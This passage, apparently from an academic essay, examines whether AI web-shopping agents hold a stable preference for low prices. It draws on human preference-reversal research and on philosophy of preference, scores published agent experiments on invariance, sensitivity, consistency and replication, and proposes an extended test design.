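Suppose the user writes that the extra battery life is worth at least $10, and Agent Q now buys the plain pair in only 4% of runs. One could conclude that the agent never had a value, since a single sentence removed its priority. On this view, the agent's stable trait is following instructions, and frugality is only its default. ABxLab's user profiles, which made one stated preference dominate the choice, might support this reading.

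On the other side, people who act for others often set their own priorities aside. If a thrifty office manager orders the expensive chair that the director asked for, we don't conclude that the manager is extravagant. The specification also covers only users who have stated no preference, so obeying a stated preference can't refute the specification. A tendency that nothing could override would also be a strange sort of preference. Guala points out that if someone's cocaine habit were completely unaffected by its cost, the theory of choice wouldn't explain it.

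Part of this disagreement is open to testing. The tester can ask for luxury headphones and offer two luxury pairs, one at $300 and one at $375 with a single optional extra. If Agent Q still takes the cheaper pair about 80% of the time, the instruction has narrowed the range and the priority still governs what the user left open. That is how the office manager behaves, and it seems reasonable to call it a value. If the share drops to about 41%, the rate when there is nothing to save, the instruction has switched the priority off, and "default" is the better word. (The tester should first check that the agent cares about the two extras equally.)

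### People fail these tests too

Many people would fail at least one of these tests, and we still call some of them frugal. The best-known failure is preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

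The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to get rid of the effect. In the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that they aimed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. According to Slovic, they worked from a list of 13 criticisms and possible artefacts. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott gave people special incentives, controlled for income and question order, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists conduct the study in case people behaved oddly around psychologists.

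Most preference reversals come from differences in how people are asked, rather than from an inconsistent ranking. In a 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, the reversal rate was 40% to 50%, but only a tenth of the reversals involved cyclical choices. The rest broke procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference, mainly because people overpriced the riskier bet. One explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the amounts of money in the options. In a separate study from the same year, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky found that reversals were less common with prizes such as dinners and cinema passes (24%) than with cash (41%).

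The effect can be large even when the options aren't gambles. When people chose between two highway safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. Slovic takes results like these to show that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of consulting one they already have.

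A similar test for a web agent would compare purchases with bids. In some runs the agent buys one of the two pairs of headphones at the listed prices, and in others it enters the most it will pay for each pair in an auction. An agent that takes the $40 pair over the $50 pair has valued the extra battery life at less than $10. If its bids are usually $15 apart, the two methods give contradictory results, which a tester who used only one method would miss.

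Attribution comes in degrees, so asking an agent for stable preferences need not be unfair, even if people construct theirs. Slovic applies his claim that preferences are constructed to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It needn't cover a shopper who has bought the same milk for years. Even for gambles, experience can make preferences more consistent. Slovic reports that two research teams eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though Collins and James (2015), describing a later published paper by one of those teams, say only that reversals were reduced.

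An agent, like a person, can be firmly frugal about groceries, be slightly frugal about hotels and have no settled attitude to gambles. But a claim that an agent is frugal to some degree can be impossible to refute, because it is true of any agent that sometimes buys the cheaper item. The claim needs to specify how much an irrelevant change alters the agent's choice, how much money the agent gives up as a result, and which purchases the tester covered.

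Human inconsistency also isn't evidence that an agent has a value. We wouldn't call a person frugal if they bought whatever was at the top of the page, even if most people did the same. The comparison with people is a good reason to accept small failures in an agent, but not to ignore large ones.

### What a preference is

Some of these verdicts depend on what a preference is. On one view, still influential in economics, a preference is only a summary of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute a strong version to Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that two theories are equivalent if they imply the same choices. On that view, whether Agent Q is frugal or only guessing is a real question only if the two accounts predict different purchases in some situation.

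Guala's pizza example is a problem for this view, because the view can't distinguish Tony from Vincent without mentioning their beliefs. He concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can produce them. Tony might avoid pepperoni pizza once because of a gut feeling, once because he remembers being ill, and later out of habit, yet have the same preference throughout. The account extends beyond people. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water follow a demand curve, and hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala recommends explaining such dispositions with "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

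Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real mental states that help cause choices. They point out that archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Choices can likewise be evidence of preferences. Our best theories of decision-making include preferences, they argue, and economists should accept what their best theories require, as other scientists normally do. They define a mental state at least partly by its role, and the role of a preference is to motivate action. Thoma reports in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers of decision theory and social science take preferences to be mental states that can't be reduced to choices.

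This argument applies to web agents only if preferences are part of the best theory of their behavior. That isn't true of an agent that nearly always buys the first product it sees, because a rule about position predicts its purchases better.

A fourth view, held by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that we are right to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. For example, someone playing a chess computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen. On this view, reliable prediction is enough to justify the attribution, even if no one has found a hidden state behind it.

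| Case | Summary of choices | Disposition | Mental state | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys the first item, on pages that listed the cheapest first | Prefers the cheapest, on the choices so far | No preference for low prices | No preference for low prices | None, since a position rule predicts better |
| Buys cheaply because it expects the user to want that | Prefers the cheaper option | Prefers to suit the user | Prefers to suit the user | Prefers to suit the user, if that predicts better |
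| Two accounts that predict the same choices in every possible test | No difference | No difference in the disposition | One may be true and the other false | No fact about which is right |

The hotel result counts against general frugality on all four views, and the headphone results support at least a limited preference on all four. The views differ on how to describe an agent that acts on a guess about the user, and on what to do if no test of its choices can distinguish that guess from a priority of its own. In that case, Dietrich and List would look for other kinds of evidence, which for people include verbal reports and psychological data. A web agent's reports of its reasons are unreliable, so the tester would have to examine the model's internal workings. On Dennett's view, that examination could help only by improving predictions of what the agent will buy.

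## How many of the conditions published studies meet

The best-documented experiments on web agents measure how position and price affect purchases, but none tests whether the purchases fit one ranking. Of the researchers who ran these experiments, only Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that agents hold particular values. The others aimed to measure biases or responses to particular cues. An evaluator therefore has to distinguish what the researchers concluded from what their experiment could have shown about a stable value orientation, since they may never have claimed that the agent has one.

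### A rule with three outcomes

Scoring studies with different aims requires a common claim. Suppose the claim is that the agents prioritize low total spending when the user has stated no preference. Each study gets one of three scores on each of the four conditions.

| Score | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Tested and met | The researchers varied the feature in question independently of the others, and most agents behaved as the condition requires |
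| Tested and failed | The researchers varied the feature in the same way, and most agents clearly did not behave as required |
| Not tested | The researchers didn't vary the feature, or ran too few trials to tell |

A count of passed tests doesn't distinguish failed tests, which are evidence against the claim, from missing tests, which leave it undecided. By that count, Gebreegziabher et al. and Yu et al. would both score zero, although only Yu et al. found evidence that irrelevant changes affect the choice.

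The rule's standard for sensitivity is lenient, requiring only that agents buy less of a product as its price rises. Its standard for replication is stricter and counts only repeated results about spending.

### Studies that don't qualify

A study qualifies only if agents choose between options on web pages without instructions about what the user prefers. This excludes many shopping benchmarks. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find products on the live web for shoppers who had each written at least 100 Amazon reviews. GPT-5-mini turned each shopper's history into a description and a checklist of preferences, including sensitivity to price, and a language model judged the agents' suggestions against the checklist. Agents received the description even in tasks with no search query, so the results show how well they serve a stated preference. The researchers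 also couldn't change one price or position at a time on live sites.

They found that agents had trouble taking prices and reviews into account, largely because they handled dynamic content poorly and struggled to find products with enough reviews. An agent that seems indifferent to price on a real site may therefore have failed to read the price.

### What each experiment could have shown

Gebreegziabher and colleagues could test whether agents follow a value named in the prompt, but not what agents value when the prompt names none. They list using only one scaffold and a fixed set of promotional cues among their limitations, but don't mention that they did not vary price or order.

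Allouah and colleagues make a narrower claim. They present ACES as a way to study agents when no product is objectively the right choice, and they report how strongly each cue affects purchases. Their design could support the claim that agents respond to price, or refute the claim that only price matters.

Cherep and colleagues write mostly about biases, but they also suggest that models may differ less in what they value than in how long they take to act on it. Their results make this doubtful, since the effect of price when ratings were equal ranged from negligible to nearly decisive across models.

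Yu and colleagues say they study agents' preferences, but they changed only the appearance and placement of items. Those changes could show that agents' choices are not invariant to presentation, but they could not show anything about spending.

### The scores

The table covers the replica sites that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built, along with ACES, ABxLab and VAF.

| Testbed | Invariance | Sensitivity | Consistency | Replication |
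|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica sites | Not tested. Badges never moved, and the sites reused stored rankings. | Not tested. The researchers varied no prices. | Not tested. No task offered the same options in new combinations. | Not tested. There was about one baseline run per task and agent. |
| ACES | Failed. Moving a product to another row changed its odds, even when the prompt told agents to ignore position. | Met. All three models bought a product less often as its randomly varied price rose. | Not tested. Every page in a category showed the same eight products. | Met for shopping. The response to price recurred on new pages, seven weeks later, with another prompt and in text. |
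| ABxLab | Failed. Viewing order significantly affected 13 of 17 models when ratings were equal. | Met. Thirteen of 17 models significantly favoured the cheaper product in the original pairs. | Transitivity not tested. Pairing neighbours in a price-sorted list never produced all three pairs from a set of three. | Met for shopping. For 12 of 17 models, the preference for the cheaper product was significant in two separate sets of pairs. |
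| VAF | Failed. Coloured backgrounds and larger cards drew more clicks to the same item. | Not tested. Prices stayed the same in all 48 variants. | Not tested. Each site had one page with one set of items. | Not tested. The study found no response to price that it could repeat. |

The counts are as follows.

| Condition | Tested and met | Tested and failed | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 0 | 3 | 1 |
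| Sensitivity | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Consistency | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Replication | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Published studies test consistency less often than any other condition. Cherep and colleagues also ran a small experiment with three options, so the consistency score for ABxLab covers only transitivity.

Other experiments from 2026 add to the evidence against invariance. Presentation affected what agents chose in Halimeh and colleagues' grocery experiment, Wadi and Ma's shopping sessions and *A Cue's Hidden Price*, at least for some models or settings.

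### Behind the scores

The invariance score for ACES leaves out an experiment on product titles. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title using only real features. They then compared 200 trials before and after the change, with the products in the same positions. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 for GPT-4.1. The change in share was significant in about a quarter of the 24 combinations of category and model, and the largest gain was 23.6 points. The product and its price stayed the same, but wording is a contested feature because a title can carry information. For example, one new title described a desk pad as "Large".

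Some of the VAF failures may reflect incomplete search rather than biased choice. Yu and colleagues recorded how often an agent's reasoning mentioned the target item. For UI-TARS 7B, moving the item from first to last place cut clicks from 25.6% to 11.1% and mentions from 55.6% to 28.6%, so the agent may often not have considered the item. OpenAI's agent mentioned an item in the sidebar in 45% of runs but clicked it in only 5.5%, so it had often noticed the item and passed it over.

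The replication score for ACES is better supported, but only for shopping as a whole. Allouah and colleagues report 15 price coefficients for the three models, not counting those from prompts that described the user as price sensitive. The 15 cover two dates, two prompts and two page formats, and all are negative, from −1.59 to −2.58. But each pools eight product categories, so a coefficient of −1.6 could combine a strong response to the price of staplers with none to the price of washing machines. The researchers could check this by estimating a separate coefficient for each category from the same purchases.

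These agents pass on sensitivity but might not meet the specification for frugality. If two products differed only in price, the main ACES coefficients imply that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would buy the one that costs 20% less 59% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62% of the time. The specification requires 70%, even though its cheaper option has a drawback.

However, those predictions are poor for very similar products. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude bought it in 99.5% of trials, whereas the coefficients predict about 13%. Claude's response to price evidently depends on how alike the products are, so we can't use the coefficients to predict whether Claude would reach 70% on the headphones.

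This also affects how to test transitivity. Suppose Claude nearly always picks a $40 stapler over an identical one at $40.40, but picks a very different stapler half the time when it is paired with either of them. Those choices are sensible, but they violate the strong form of stochastic transitivity, which requires Claude to pick the $40 stapler over the different one nearly every time. Tests that include near-copies should use the weak or moderate form.

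A score for a whole study can also hide an agent that does better than the rest. In ABxLab, Llama 4 Maverick came close to passing on both invariance and sensitivity. It strongly favoured the cheaper product when ratings were equal, and none of its three order effects was significant (5.2, −2.2 and −12.8 points). But a nonsignificant effect can still be large, as GPT-4o Mini's order effect of −21.1 points in the original pairs was, so these results don't establish invariance. That would require an equivalence test on Maverick with more product pairs.

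### Scoring the claim of conformity

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also claim that agents lean towards conformity, and the scores would be different for that claim because the relevant attribute is popularity. Allouah and colleagues varied the number of reviews at random and found that doubling it would offset a price increase of 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, 37% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cherep and colleagues found that calling a product a best seller increased its purchases even when ratings and prices were equal.

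Neither study controlled for what popularity implies about quality, so sensitivity remains untested for conformity.

### Studies that question models directly

Some researchers have tested consistency by asking models questions, without any browsing. Their claims are about how models rank outcomes, portfolios or other options, so the next table lists each study's score against the preferences it measured.

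| Study | Tested and met | Tested and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Invariance to wording, spelling and labels on two models; few cycles in the largest models | None |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Sensitivity to return and risk; the weak form of transitivity in most sets of three | Invariance to order in some trade-offs between return and risk |
| Chawla and colleagues | None | The strong form of transitivity, in nearly every case |
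| Ford and colleagues | None | Agreement between two ways of asking what an option is worth |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Replication of the broad ranking across tasks | Replication of the detailed ranking across tasks |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | None | Invariance to order in several models |

Four of these six studies test some form of consistency, while none of the four web-agent studies do. Consistent answers to direct questions don't show that an agent would pass a web test, where it also has to find the relevant attributes on the page. But the same methods can be used on the web, because choosing between two products on a page is also a pairwise comparison.

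### The smallest addition to an existing testbed

ACES needs the least work to meet the conditions because its mock shop already varies position, price and badges. The shop lacks pages that offer the same products in different combinations.

For each of the eight categories, the tester could write three versions of one product. The plain version costs 20% less than the middle one, which costs 20% less than the top one. Each step up in price adds more of one optional extra, such as a longer warranty for a washing machine. A fourth version, the decoy, costs more than the middle version and offers less than the plain one.

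| Page | Choice sets | Runs per set | Total runs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three versions | 24 | 120 | 2,880 | Invariance and transitivity |
| Plain and middle at the same price | 8 | 60 | 480 | Sensitivity |
| Plain 40% cheaper than middle | 8 | 60 | 480 | Sensitivity |
| Plain, middle and decoy | 8 | 120 | 960 | Independence |
| Total | 48 | | 4,800 | |

An agent would need 4,800 runs, compared with the 4,000 pages each model received in the main ACES experiment. Most of the runs are for the invariance test. In the first row of the table, each product comes first in half the runs, which gives 1,440 runs per order. If the agent buys the cheaper version 80% of the time and order has no effect, the tester has an 84% chance of showing that any order effect is within 5 percentage points. If the effect varies between the 24 pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points,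 and the tester wants to generalise to other pairs, that chance falls to about 58%.

The same runs can test badges if the tester puts a badge on one of the two products at random. The page should state that both the order and the badge placement are random.

To test sensitivity, the tester compares the plain version's share when it costs the same as the middle version, 20% less and 40% less. To test consistency, the tester checks the three pairs in each category for cycles and whether adding the decoy changes the odds between the plain and middle versions. An agent choosing by coin flip would avoid cycles in all eight categories about 10% of the time, but would favour the cheaper version in all 24 pairs about once in 17 million attempts. The test should therefore require the agent to favour the cheaper version in every pair, not just to avoid cycles.

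Testing for replication needs no additional runs. Each run can use a new page with different photographs, brands and descriptions, though the products on any one page should share a brand. Half the runs can use a reworded request, and half can take place two weeks later. The tester should report each category separately. With 360 runs across a category's three pairs, a share of 80% has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 percentage points.

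These runs would support a claim about eight kinds of shopping on small pages. The claim in the specification also covers flights, hotels and rental cars, which aren't in ACES. The replica sites include all three, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues have published their code. The same design takes 600 runs for each kind of purchase, or 1,800 for all three. About a quarter of the runs on those sites failed in the original study, so the tester should plan for roughly 2,400 attempts.
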